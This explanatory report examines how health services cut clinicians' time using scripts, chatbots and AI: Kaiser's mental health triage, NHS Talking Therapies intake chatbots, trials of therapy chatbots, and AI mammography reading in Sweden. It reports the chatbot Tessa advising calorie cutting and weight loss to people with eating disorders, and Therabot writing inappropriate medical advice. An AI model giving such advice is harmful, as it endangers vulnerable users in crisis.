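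Regulators have confirmed some related problems but have not ruled on the new system. In a February 2025 survey, the Department of Managed Health Care found that Kaiser had failed to show enough oversight to ensure proper suicide screening. In the passages the union quotes from the survey, the department doesn't blame scripts or unlicensed staff. The department has since said it is investigating the union's latest complaint, according to Abridged's *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients*.

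A federal settlement more closely matches the union's allegations. In February 2026 Kaiser agreed to pay more than $28 million to patients who had gone outside its network for mental health care between 2021 and 2024. According to the settlement announcement, Kaiser had used patients' answers to questionnaires "to improperly prevent patients from receiving care". Kaiser says the matter did not involve AI, which may well be right, but a fixed questionnaire can keep people from care without it. Most of that period came before Northern California changed its triage, so the settlement provides little evidence about the present scripts.

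An earlier penalty may help explain why Kaiser made the change. In 2023 it agreed to pay the state $50 million for failings that included slow care and too few mental health providers, according to KFF Health News' *Kaiser Permanente Back in the Hot Seat Over Mental Health Care*. Kaiser replaced its triage therapists within months. A company ordered to offer faster appointments with a limited supply of therapists has a reason to move them from the phones to treatment.

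### Where the saving comes from

Kaiser has not published what it saves, and it did not respond when Healthcare Brew (2025) asked whether the algorithm it uses for triage in Southern California saves money. According to Courthouse News, the union alleges that Kaiser began making similar changes there in 2019 to cut costs.

A rough calculation shows how much a script can save without AI. Suppose a therapist costs $90 an hour and a representative $30 (both invented figures). A 12-minute call with the therapist costs $18 and a three-minute call with the representative costs $1.50, so the script saves $16.50 per call. Replacing the representative with free software would save only another $1.50, so about 92% of the possible saving comes before the call is automated. The calculation leaves out calls that representatives transfer to therapists and the cost of correcting mistakes.

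The change also frees therapists' time. If 2,000 people call each week, the low end of the union's "thousands", saving 12 minutes per call frees 400 hours, the weekly hours of ten full-time therapists. The best argument for Kaiser's system is that therapists can spend this time treating people who would otherwise wait. But Marcucci-Morris and Khalsa told Romeo that they now spend more time calming patients whom the system sent to the wrong place.

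### The strike and the contract

On 18 March 2026, about 2,400 Kaiser mental health professionals in Northern California held a one-day strike, and more than 23,000 nurses joined them, according to the Associated Press's *2,400 Kaiser mental health professionals strike in Northern California over AI concerns* (2026). The therapists were protesting the loss of licensed triage and what they saw as the threat from AI. They also objected to Kaiser's demands to cut the time they spend on notes and patients' messages.

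Kaiser was not using AI for therapy, but the union wanted protection before the technology improved enough for Kaiser to want it. It asked for a contract clause stating that AI "is not to replace but to assist" employees. The union says Kaiser has refused. Such a clause could prevent Kaiser from replacing therapists with AI later, but it would not have stopped Kaiser from replacing them with clerks following a script.

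The union also opposes three of Kaiser's proposals. According to KALW's *SF Supervisors push back on Kaiser’s use of AI in mental health* (2026), these would let Kaiser outsource care, exclude therapists from clinical decision-making and refer more patients to AI-based therapy platforms. Kaiser says it does not use AI to make clinical decisions or replace licensed clinicians.

In July San Francisco's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on the dispute, but Kaiser's executives declined to attend. On 1 September the board adopted a resolution urging Kaiser to limit its use of AI in mental health care (Gokhale, 2026, *San Francisco supervisors call on Kaiser to limit use of AI*). The resolution doesn't bind Kaiser, but the city, its school district and other local public employers paid the company $508 million in premiums last year. Mediation was due to begin in August, but by 2 September the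 two sides had no contract.

Kaiser has bargained over AI with other workers. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* describes how its agreement with the Alliance of Health Care Unions gives workers a say in decisions about AI.

### The California bills

Unions also asked the state for the protections they could not get in contracts. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979, a bill on clinical AI, and vetoed two other bills that would have protected health care workers. Unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026).

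From January 2027, California's AB 1979 will require health facilities to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals keep their independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), it also forbids providers from using AI to perform clinical tasks reserved for licensed professionals, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing them. An earlier version would have banned outright the use of AI to replace professional judgement, but an Assembly committee softened it. The California Hospital Association became neutral on the bill after it was amended, according to the association's *Bill Tracker*.

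The ban on directing unlicensed staff may not apply to Kaiser's call centre, although its wording seems to fit. California's existing law on insurers' software, SB 1120, defines AI as a system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs", and a script with fixed branches arguably does not infer anything. If regulators read AB 1979 the same way, it would stop Kaiser from giving its representatives an AI tool that made clinical judgements, but would leave the present script to the older law on telephone triage. Kaiser might also argue that its scripts fall under AB 1979's exemption for administrative tools, such as those for scheduling.

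The vetoed bills would have gone further:

- AB 2575 would have banned employers from punishing clinicians for overriding AI. Kaiser and the hospital association opposed it. Newsom objected that its standard of proof was impractical and that the labor commissioner, who would have handled complaints, lacks the medical expertise to judge standards of care.
- SB 903 would have required licensed professionals to review and approve AI-generated triage and treatment decisions in psychotherapy. Newsom said that its scope was broad enough to harm legitimate clinical tools.

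### Whether the script leads to AI

A script makes triage easier to automate because it fixes the questions, the possible answers and what follows from each. Software that replaced the representative would only have to read out a few questions and follow the branches, while software that replaced a therapist would have to hold a 15-minute conversation and notice what the caller left out. Kaiser records callers' answers in their medical files, so it could test a new tool on past cases. It could also compare the tool with a three-minute script, which is a much easier standard to beat than a therapist. An AI tool that asked sensible follow-up questions might be safer than the script.

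The history at Kaiser only partly fits this argument. The E-Visit started in Northern California shortly before the telephone scripts, so Kaiser handed the work to cheaper staff and automated it at about the same time, rather than automating it later. It could automate the online route quickly because the standard questionnaires already existed.

There is also little sign so far that Kaiser has replaced the scripts with AI. In April 2026 it told NPR that it was evaluating an intake tool from the British company Limbic but was not using it. In September it told KALW that it does not use AI to make clinical decisions, which leaves open whether it has since adopted Limbic's tool for gathering information. By then Kaiser had used scripts in Southern California for about seven years, if the union's dates are right. The psychiatrist John Torous told NPR that AI tools for mental health are not well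 tested and can be very expensive to run. Kaiser may have little reason to hurry, since it has perhaps $1.50 per call left to save.

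## Therapy with less therapist time: England's NHS and an American helpline

NHS Talking Therapies, England's public service for adults with depression and anxiety disorders, requires a trained clinician to assess every patient, unlike Kaiser, which uses a script to route most callers. Chatbots collect information from patients before the assessment, and digital programmes deliver much of the treatment afterwards, with a practitioner helping for a fraction of the usual time. An American charity, the National Eating Disorders Association, went further in 2023 by deciding to close a helpline staffed by people and steer users towards a chatbot. It then withdrew the chatbot for giving harmful advice.

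### How the English service works

NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression Manual* (2018), last updated in 2024, describes how patients enter the service and how clinicians assess them. People can refer themselves without seeing a family doctor. A clinician then identifies the main problem, agrees a safety plan and chooses a treatment with the patient. Under the manual, clinicians should check for every condition the service treats, because questionnaires can mislead. For example, many people with disabling social anxiety score low on the GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire because they avoid the situations they fear.

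Most patients then enter stepped care, which saves therapists' time without any software by trying the least intensive suitable treatment first. Someone with mild depression might work through self-help material with a psychological wellbeing practitioner, whose training is shorter than a therapist's. Patients who don't recover move up to a full course of therapy. People with severe depression, post-traumatic stress disorder or social anxiety should skip the first step.

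Patients fill in questionnaires at every session. On the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, a score of 10 or more out of 27 counts as a clinical case, and a change of at least 6 points is "reliable", meaning too large to be measurement error. A patient whose score falls from 16 to 9 has reliably recovered on this measure, but a fall from 11 to 9 is too small to count, even though it also ends below the cut-off.

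According to NHS England, the service received 138,216 referrals in May 2026. That month 50,884 patients finished a course, and 48.1% of them reliably recovered, against a target of 51% in NHS England's *Service standards*. A finished course can be as short as two sessions, yet PoliticsHome reports that only 38% of people referred in 2021–22 finished one. The recovery rate leaves out people who don't finish, so a tool that kept more people in treatment could help many of them without raising the rate. The rate could also rise without anyone being helped if a tool deterred the most unwell people.

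### A chatbot before the assessment

Limbic, whose intake tool Kaiser was evaluating in April 2026, makes a chatbot called Limbic Access that therapy services put on their websites. It checks whether a person is eligible, asks about symptoms, gives them the standard questionnaires and sends the clinician a report. About 40% of Talking Therapies services use it, according to NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025). NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies are worth paying for.

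In July 2025 NICE recommended Limbic Access and a rival, Wysa Digital Referral Assistant, for three years while the companies gather more evidence. NICE appraised them only as tools for collecting information. It left out the Limbic software's ability to suggest a diagnosis because, under the manual, nobody should assign a diagnosis before a clinician has assessed the patient.

Limbic charges between £4.20 and £6.59 per referral, depending on volume. Wysa charges £1.39 to £3.90, plus a set-up fee of £10,180 for each service. If an hour of a clinician's time costs £40 (an invented figure), Limbic's software has to save between six and ten minutes per referral to pay for itself.

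But NICE doesn't expect services to make that saving. Its experts said that clinicians would use any spare minutes to talk with the patient in more depth, so each clinician would see the same number of people. The benefit would have to come from better assessments. NICE calculated that, with no time saved, the licence would be good value if each referral produced 0.0003 of a quality-adjusted life year, or about two and a half hours of full health. At NICE's threshold of £20,000 per year of full health, that is worth £6. This is a very small benefit, but no study has yet shown that either chatbot produces it, and the calculation leaves out training and safety checks.

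NICE judged the risk to be low because a clinician still makes the decision and patients can refer themselves in other ways. But its experts worried that the software might select what clinicians see and so lead them to a wrong diagnosis, which would be automation bias early in care. According to the manual, clinicians are fairly good at spotting depression but often miss anxiety disorders. A clinician who has just read a report predicting depression may stop looking for anything else.

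Limbic's report also includes a risk level, although the manual tells clinicians not to sort patients into low, medium and high risk. Four in five of the people in contact with mental health services who died by suicide had been rated "low risk" at their last contact. The manual therefore recommends that clinicians agree a safety plan with every patient. A risk level would do harm if it led a clinician to spend less time on that plan.

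Some services already go further than the manual allows. NICE's *Supporting documents for consultation* (2025) notes that in some areas people start a digital treatment before a clinician has assessed them. There, the software, or whoever configured it, has become the decision-maker. NICE does not say how many patients this affects.

### What the Limbic studies found

The largest study of assessments is *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023). It compared 21,568 patients who referred themselves through the chatbot with 43,294 who came to the same nine services by other routes, such as a phone call or a family doctor's referral.

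| Outcome | Chatbot | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of assessment | 41.6 minutes | 54.4 minutes |
| Wait for assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days |
| Wait for treatment | 75.6 days | 80.6 days |
| Dropped out | 21.9% | 26.7% |
| Moved to a different level of treatment | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Reliably recovered | 58% | 27.4% |

These results are observational. Patients chose their own route, and those who used the chatbot were slightly less ill on average. The researchers adjusted for severity, but had no data on the comparison group's age, sex or ethnicity and could not measure patients' motivation.

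The gap in recovery is too large to be credible as an effect of the chatbot, because it is hard to see how answering questionnaires before an assessment could double anyone's chance of recovery. About 20,300 patients in the study finished treatment, some 6,000 of them from the chatbot group, which puts the recovery rate for both groups combined at about 36%, well below the recent national figure of 48%. The comparison group did unusually badly, which suggests that the two routes attracted very different patients.

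The finding that assessments got shorter is more believable, but the chatbot may not have made the work quicker. Everyturn Mental Health, the company running the nine services, used patients' scores to set the length of their appointments, and milder cases could get shorter slots. Scheduling could therefore account for part of the 12.7 minutes saved. Shorter appointments still save the provider money, but they do so by cutting clinicians' time with patients, which NICE was told would not happen.

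Rollwage and colleagues interpret the fall in treatment changes as a sign of more accurate assessment. However, stepped care is supposed to move patients to more intensive treatment when a lighter one fails, so fewer changes could also mean that patients were easier to treat or that staff missed some who needed more.

Comparing patients within the chatbot group avoids some of these problems. About 3% of them skipped the clinical questions. Their assessments took 12.3 minutes longer, and a smaller share recovered (46.9%, against 58.7% of those who answered). But only 153 of the patients who skipped the questions finished treatment, and people who find such questions too upsetting to answer may also find therapy harder. If the chatbot's information improved the choice of treatment, patients who answered the questions should have changed treatment less often, but there was no significant difference.

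Limbic also claims 93% accuracy across eight common disorders, a figure the American Hospital Association has repeated. If the company compared its predictions with the diagnoses in patients' records, software that overlooked the same anxiety disorders as clinicians would score well. NICE's experts recommended comparing diagnoses with those from a recognised gold-standard assessment.

Habicht and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment*, found that referrals rose 15% at services that adopted the chatbot and 6% at similar services that did not. Comparing whole services is a stronger design because the result doesn't depend on which patients chose the chatbot. The increase was larger among ethnic minorities, but self-referral had a similar effect before chatbots. At a pilot site in Newham, east London, 22.2% of the people who referred themselves were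 black, compared with 15.9% of those referred by their doctors, according to *Improving access to psychological therapy*. More referrals lengthen the queue unless the service can treat more people. In a commentary that Wigmore describes, Jacqueline Sin, a professor of mental health nursing, said researchers still have to show that better access leads to good treatment.

NICE points out that most of the published studies' authors had ties to Limbic. Its review found no randomised trial of either chatbot as an intake tool, though one would be easy to design. A service could have everyone answer the chatbot's questions, then show the report to a randomly chosen half of the assessing clinicians.

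### Digital programmes and the hours they save

Even if Limbic's figure is right, intake software saves less than 13 minutes per patient. Digital treatment could save about thirty times as much time. The patient uses a website or an app to work through lessons and exercises based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). A practitioner encourages her to finish, suggests extra material and reviews her progress, according to NICE's *The technology*.

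Future Care Capital reports that NICE assumed 90 minutes of a therapist's time per patient for depression instead of eight hours, and four hours for anxiety instead of ten. National Health Executive gives the same saving for anxiety, about 6,000 hours per 1,000 patients. Digital Health's *Digital mental health technologies could save NHS time, says NICE* puts the saving for social anxiety at almost 2,500 hours per 1,000 patients.

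These estimates compare digital treatment with face-to-face therapy. But many patients with milder depression would otherwise have had ordinary guided self-help, perhaps with a workbook, rather than eight hours with a therapist. NICE classes the digital programmes as a form of guided self-help. Replacing a workbook with an app saves far less. A service makes the large savings only if it gives the app to people who would otherwise have seen a therapist, and quality matters most for those patients.

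By September 2024 NICE had recommended seven digital programmes for adults with depression or anxiety, all for use while developers gathered more evidence. A clinician must assess each patient first. The 2024 version of NICE's *Digitally enabled therapies for adults with depression* allows two programmes for depression, provided a trained practitioner or therapist supports the patient. NICE last updated this guidance in January 2025.

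Use of internet-enabled therapy is still modest. NHS England counted 15,610 such sessions in May 2026, equivalent to roughly 4% of the total for patients who finished treatment that month. Those patients had about 430,000 sessions, an average of 8.5 each.

*Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence and Online Psychotherapy Initiative to Improve Access* reports that therapists at a Canadian hospital clinic spent about 15 minutes on each patient at the lowest level of care, instead of an hour face to face. At the next two levels, they added weekly check-ins of about 12 minutes. The wait for the clinic's general stream fell from around seven months to two. The study compared the clinic with its own past, so other changes may have contributed, but a cut this large in therapist time should shorten waits.

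Shorter contact may not lower the total cost. The psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman writes in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' collection that therapy by phone and video can be as good as therapy in person, but that he has seen no convincing evidence that it makes care cheaper.

### What the human supporter adds

If 90 minutes of support can replace eight hours of therapy, a budget-holder will ask whether patients need any support at all. The REEACT trial (Gilbody and colleagues, 2015) came close to testing this in ordinary English general practices. The researchers randomly assigned 691 patients with depression to their doctor's usual care, or to usual care plus one of two computerised CBT programmes, Beating the Blues or MoodGYM. Patients using a programme received phone calls that offered encouragement and technical help but no therapy.

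After four months, 50% of the Beating the Blues group and 49% of the MoodGYM group were still depressed, compared with 44% of those who had only usual care. The differences were not statistically significant, so the trial detected neither benefit nor harm from the programmes. The median patient completed only two sessions of Beating the Blues or one of MoodGYM.

Few patients in REEACT got through the lessons, so the trial doesn't show that the lessons were useless. But a health service needs to know what happens to everyone it offers a programme to, including patients who stop after one session. NICE had recommended Beating the Blues in 2006, after promising trials in which the programme's developers took part. It later failed in an independent trial, which is a good reason to wait for independent trials of Limbic.

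Gilbody's team then tested more support in REEACT-2 (2017), in which 369 patients used MoodGYM and about half also had structured phone sessions with a trained worker. At four months, the odds of no longer being depressed were about twice as high for those who had the sessions. By twelve months, the advantage had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant.

The broadest evidence comes from Karyotaki and colleagues (2021). *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* used individual patient records from 39 randomised trials with 9,751 participants. These records let the researchers study who benefits from guidance, which published averages can't show reliably. After treatment, patients with guidance scored 0.8 points lower on the PHQ-9 than those without it (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 1.4), but the researchers found no difference at six and twelve months. Both kinds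 of treatment did better than the control conditions.

Initial severity made the largest difference to these results. Guidance added little for people who scored 5 to 9 at the start, but people who scored above 9 did better with it. The NHS counts a score of 10 or more as a clinical case, so the patients who benefit from a supporter are largely the ones Talking Therapies is meant to treat. Unguided programmes may well be good enough for people with milder symptoms, if someone has correctly identified them.

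Dropout is the main weakness of unguided treatment. In an earlier analysis of 2,705 people in ten trials of self-guided programmes, Karyotaki and colleagues (2015) found that about 70% had stopped before completing three-quarters of the modules. Patients with a supporter have someone who expects them to continue and who may also notice when they get worse. Noticing this has little effect on average symptom scores, since only a few patients become dangerously ill during a trial.

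An average gain of 0.8 points is small, so the case for support depends on how else the hours could be used. At 90 minutes each, supporting 1,000 patients takes 1,500 hours, enough to give about 188 other people eight hours of therapy. If the service dropped support, the 1,000 patients would lose 800 points in total. To outweigh that loss, the 188 would have to gain more than 4.3 points each, compared with getting nothing. That is possible, so a manager with a long waiting list could defend unguided treatment on grounds of patient welfare as well as cost. But the 0.8 average includes people with mild symptoms, and the loss would be larger among those with clinical depression. The calculation also includes only short-term symptoms and gives a point lost by a severely ill patient the same weight as a point lost by anyone else.

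### What the therapeutic alliance does and doesn't prove

Therapists often give the therapeutic alliance, the working relationship between patient and therapist, as another reason for keeping humans involved in treatment. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires and usually divide it into agreement on goals, agreement on what to do in therapy, and a personal bond. Flückiger and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, combined 295 studies covering more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of 0.28 between alliance and outcome.

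A correlation of 0.28 means that differences in alliance account for about 8% of the differences in outcome. This correlation is among the most consistent findings in psychotherapy research, but it doesn't prove that a good alliance makes patients better. Patients who are already improving may like their therapist more as a result. People who trust others easily may form better alliances and recover faster.

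Researchers can partly separate these explanations by measuring the alliance and symptoms at every session. Flückiger and colleagues (2020) did this for early therapy sessions and found that a better alliance was followed by fewer symptoms, and vice versa. This suggests that the alliance has some effect of its own, though smaller than the raw correlation implies.

The correlation is also weak evidence of how much contact a patient needs. In the 2018 analysis it was almost the same for internet-based therapy, where a patient's only contact with the therapist may be through messages. If alliance works through agreement on goals and tasks, patient and therapist might reach much of that agreement in a short weekly call.

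People report an alliance with software too. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, a review of reviews, reports that chatbot users rate the alliance at about 3.4 out of 5 on average, and the bond at 3.8, close to the scores for CBT with a human therapist. In Germany, Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026) found early signs of an alliance among 527 people using the chatbot Clare (*Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*).

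These alliance scores are hard to compare, partly because the people who rate a chatbot are mostly those who kept using it. The usual questionnaire also asks whether the patient believes that the therapist likes her. A user who says yes about a chatbot is describing her experience, since the software may have no feelings about her. That experience might still help her keep doing the exercises. To find out, researchers would have to vary the chatbot's warmth at random and compare patients' symptoms rather than their alliance scores.

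### Chatbots in randomised trials

The early trials of therapy chatbots were small and short. According to *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a trial of Woebot had 70 participants and lasted two weeks, and a trial of a chatbot called Tess had 75 participants. Both reported less depression and anxiety. Those chatbots mostly chose from replies people had written in advance.

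Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, uses a language model to write its replies. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) reports a trial with 210 American adults who had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them the chatbot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

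Among participants with depression, symptom scores fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list. This is a standardised effect of about 0.85, which is larger than in most trials of digital therapy. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. Participants with anxiety and those at risk of an eating disorder also improved more than their comparison groups. On average, people used Therabot for more than six hours, and they rated their alliance with it about as highly as patients rate their alliance with human therapists.

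A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat because people who know that treatment is coming may put off seeking other help, while those given a new chatbot get attention, or something like it, and a reason to expect improvement. The trial therefore can't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist, or even that it is better than an ordinary self-help app. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences mentions early studies in which language models had results comparable to therapists', but nobody in the Therabot trial was assigned to a therapist.

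Clinicians remained involved in the trial. Staff read the conversations and stepped in when they saw a problem. Among the 106 people in the chatbot group, they contacted participants 28 times: 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written, such as medical advice. Heinz and colleagues therefore tested a chatbot under close human supervision. A company that sold the software without that supervision would be selling a treatment that the trial had not tested, and supervision on that scale would use up part of the saving.

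The nearest equivalent in Talking Therapies had a much less encouraging result. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a trial of the Wysa chatbot among people in London who were waiting for treatment. Of 625 people invited, only 99 agreed to take part. The researchers randomised 76 of them and lost touch with 30. Over twelve weeks, average depression scores changed by almost the same amount with the chatbot (2.62 points) as without it (2.59). With so few people left, the trial could have missed a real difference of two or three points in either direction. The low uptake is also useful evidence, since most of those invited declined a chatbot trial even though they were waiting for help. Some, however, may have objected to the research and not to the software.

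Few trials have compared a chatbot with a human therapist. Spytska (2025), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Psychotherapy*, randomly assigned 104 women with anxiety disorders in Ukrainian war zones to a chatbot called Friend or a human therapist. After eight weeks, scores on two anxiety scales had fallen by 30% and 35% in the chatbot group, and by 45% and 50% in the therapist group.

On these figures, the chatbot achieved about two-thirds of the therapists' result. This overstates its contribution, because the trial had no untreated group and some women in both groups would probably have improved anyway. But the therapists saw their patients for an hour three times a week, for a total of 24 sessions. That is nearly three times the average course in Talking Therapies, and few health services would pay for it. A fairer test for the NHS would compare a chatbot with eight sessions of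 therapy, or with a digital programme and 90 minutes of support.

Such a trial would also need a different design from most of those so far. A small trial may show no significant difference between a chatbot and a therapist only because it had too few patients. To show that a chatbot is good enough, researchers have to decide in advance how much worse than a therapist it may be, perhaps one or two points on the PHQ-9, and recruit enough patients to rule out a larger gap. They also have to count harms separately, because a chatbot could match a therapist's average result and still respond badly to the few people in most danger.

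### The helpline and Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association had run its American helpline for more than twenty years. A handful of paid staff supervised a changing group of volunteers, who talked to people with eating disorders and their families and helped them find treatment. NPR reported in May 2023 that nearly 70,000 people used the helpline in its last full year. At the end of March 2023, shortly after the staff voted to form a union, the association told them it would close the helpline and move to a chatbot called Tessa.

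The staff saw this as retaliation for the union. The association said it had long planned the change and gave other reasons. More callers were in crisis, including some who were suicidal or reporting abuse, and volunteers were not trained to handle them. The association's insurers and lawyers worried about liability. Some people also waited a week or more for a reply, which managers considered unacceptable.

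These reasons have some weight, and they complicate the earlier cost model, in which an institution that pays for more of the harm has more reason to keep human review. Liability can also lead an institution to withdraw a service. The association feared bearing the cost of harm and gave up the service instead of training its volunteers. That lowers the charity's own risk, but callers in crisis still have to find help elsewhere.

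Tessa had some good evidence behind it, but for a different purpose. Researchers at Washington University in St Louis and elsewhere built it to prevent eating disorders by taking users through a fixed series of conversations about body image. In *Effectiveness of a Chatbot for Eating Disorders Prevention*, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) tested it on 700 young women who were at high risk but did not have an eating disorder. Those who used Tessa worried less about their weight and shape three and six months later than those on a waiting list. The effect was small, about 0.2, compared with 0.85 for Therabot on the same scale.

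Helpline callers often have an eating disorder already, or are frightened for a child who has one, and they arrive with their own questions. A fixed course on body image can't find them a clinic or recognise an emergency. The trial did not compare Tessa with a volunteer, so it gave no reason to expect that Tessa could do a volunteer's work. The association later said that a chatbot could not replace human interaction and that it had never meant Tessa as a replacement, which is hard to reconcile with what its managers had told staff in March.

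The software had also changed since the trial. At the end of May 2023 the activist Sharon Maxwell published screenshots in which Tessa recommended losing one to two pounds a week, eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day and measuring body fat with callipers. Such advice is common in diet programmes but can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The association took Tessa offline within about a day, before the helpline was due to close.

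Cass, the company that ran Tessa and had previously traded as X2AI, the maker of Tess, said it had added generative AI to its question-and-answer feature in an upgrade the year before. The association and the researchers said they had not known about the change, but Cass said its contract allowed it. Users were therefore talking to a version that could compose answers nobody had reviewed and that the published trial had not tested. The association said that about 2,500 people had used Tessa and that it had received no similar complaints. This is weak evidence of safety, because a person with anorexia who asks for diet advice and gets it may see no reason to complain.

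The association went ahead with closing the helpline, although it no longer had the chatbot to offer in its place.

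## Breast screening: replacing one of two readers after a trial

Swedish researchers ran a trial of software for reading mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen women for breast cancer, whereas no trial had tested the chatbot Tessa for the job its charity gave it. The Swedish trial, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to the usual two human readers or to software with, for most women, a single human reader. Screening found more cancers in the software group, with 44% fewer human readings.

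### Why two people read each mammogram

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two specialists read every screening mammogram. If they disagree about recalling a woman for more tests, a third reader or a panel usually decides.

Two readers catch many more cancers than one. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* covers 257,671 mammograms taken in southern Denmark between 2014 and 2018. The first reader alone caught 63.7% of the cancers diagnosed within two years, while two readers with arbitration caught 73.9% without raising more false alarms.

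Double reading also takes up a lot of specialists' time, mostly on images of healthy breasts, because fewer than one in 100 women screened have cancer. The NHS invited 2.75 million women in 2024–25 and about 70% came, according to LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*. That makes about 1.9 million women and at least 3.8 million readings.

Britain has 29% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, a gap of almost 2,000. The shortfall is forecast to reach 39% by 2029, according to Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*. The Royal College of Radiologists told LBC that more than a fifth of breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030. The number of scans of all kinds grows by about 8% a year, according to the Cambridge radiologist Fiona Gilbert in NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*. Screening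 programmes therefore have much the same reasons to automate as the institutions in the other cases.

### How the Swedish trial worked

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the trial's procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in south-west Sweden, and 172 declined to take part. After each appointment, the hospital's image system randomly assigned the mammogram to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

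In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. If the software failed, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual.

The radiologists could see the score from the start. On images scoring 8 or more, Transpara also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to read the image themselves before turning the marks on. They were also told to recall women with the highest scores, about 1% of the group, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In both groups, a radiologist could take a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

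Partway through the trial, the researchers checked the results for the first 80,033 women and found no fall in cancer detection in the AI group, according to Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. The full results were better. This table converts them to rates per 100,000 women.

| Per 100,000 women | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
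|---|---|---|
| Human readings | 115,500 | 207,500 |
| Women recalled | 2,093 | 1,942 |
| Cancers found | 637 | 496 |
| False alarms | 1,455 | 1,447 |

Cancer detection rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). In the trial, radiologists recalled 83 more women in the AI group than in the control group. Of these, 76 had cancer and seven did not.

### What 92,000 fewer readings are worth

The AI group needed about 92,000 fewer readings per 100,000 women, because some 92% of the images lost their second reader. (Double reading comes to more than 200,000 because the trial apparently counted two further readings for each consensus meeting.)

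If a reading takes one minute (an invented figure), 92,000 readings take about 1,530 hours, slightly less than a year's work for one radiologist. Across the 1.9 million women the NHS screens each year, AI would save about 29,000 hours, the work of 18 full-time radiologists. NHS England says in *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* that AI "could free up hundreds of radiologists and other specialists". On these figures, it could free about an hour a week for each of 500 people, which would be useful but would not make up for a shortage of almost 2,000 radiologists.

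The time saved is probably also less than 44%, because the trial mostly removed the second reader from easy images and kept two readers for those most likely to take a long time to read.

The trial has not yet shown that AI saves money. The software analyses every mammogram and saves an average of 0.92 of a reading per woman. If a reading costs £2 (also an invented figure), the software must cost less than £1.84 per woman to save money on reading alone. Earlier treatment might save more, since advanced cancers cost more to treat, but finding more cancers also means more operations. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that an economic analysis was under way.

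### Interval cancers as a test of what readers missed

The number of cancers found doesn't show how many the readers missed, because a woman with a missed cancer gets a normal result. Some of these cancers are found later, when she or her doctor notices a lump. An interval cancer is a breast cancer diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. (MASAI also counted those diagnosed within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.) If AI-supported reading had missed more of the dangerous cancers, the AI group should have had more interval cancers.

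Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group (about 82 women and 93 women). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than the control group's. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the procedure narrowly met this criterion.

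Some reports overstated this result. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but that is a difference of 11 women and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The trial is weak evidence that removing most second readings prevented any interval cancers, but good evidence that it did not cause many more.

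Interval cancers are also an imperfect measure of mistakes, since some tumours grow quickly after a mammogram that was truly normal. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 31% of the women. If that share applied in Sweden, a human reader who never missed a visible sign would have prevented about 29 of the control group's 93 interval cancers.

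### Whether the extra cancers mattered

Screening can also do harm through overdiagnosis, the detection of a cancer that would never have troubled the woman in her lifetime. She may then have unnecessary surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry. A program that is very good at finding small tumours could increase overdiagnosis, which would look like success if the program were judged by the number of cancers found.

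The trial's figures don't rule out overdiagnosis. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The other 65 or so might have been found at the next screening, years later, or never. Gommers and colleagues report higher sensitivity in the AI group (80.5%, compared with 73.8% in the control group), but each overdiagnosed cancer raises this figure, because sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers.

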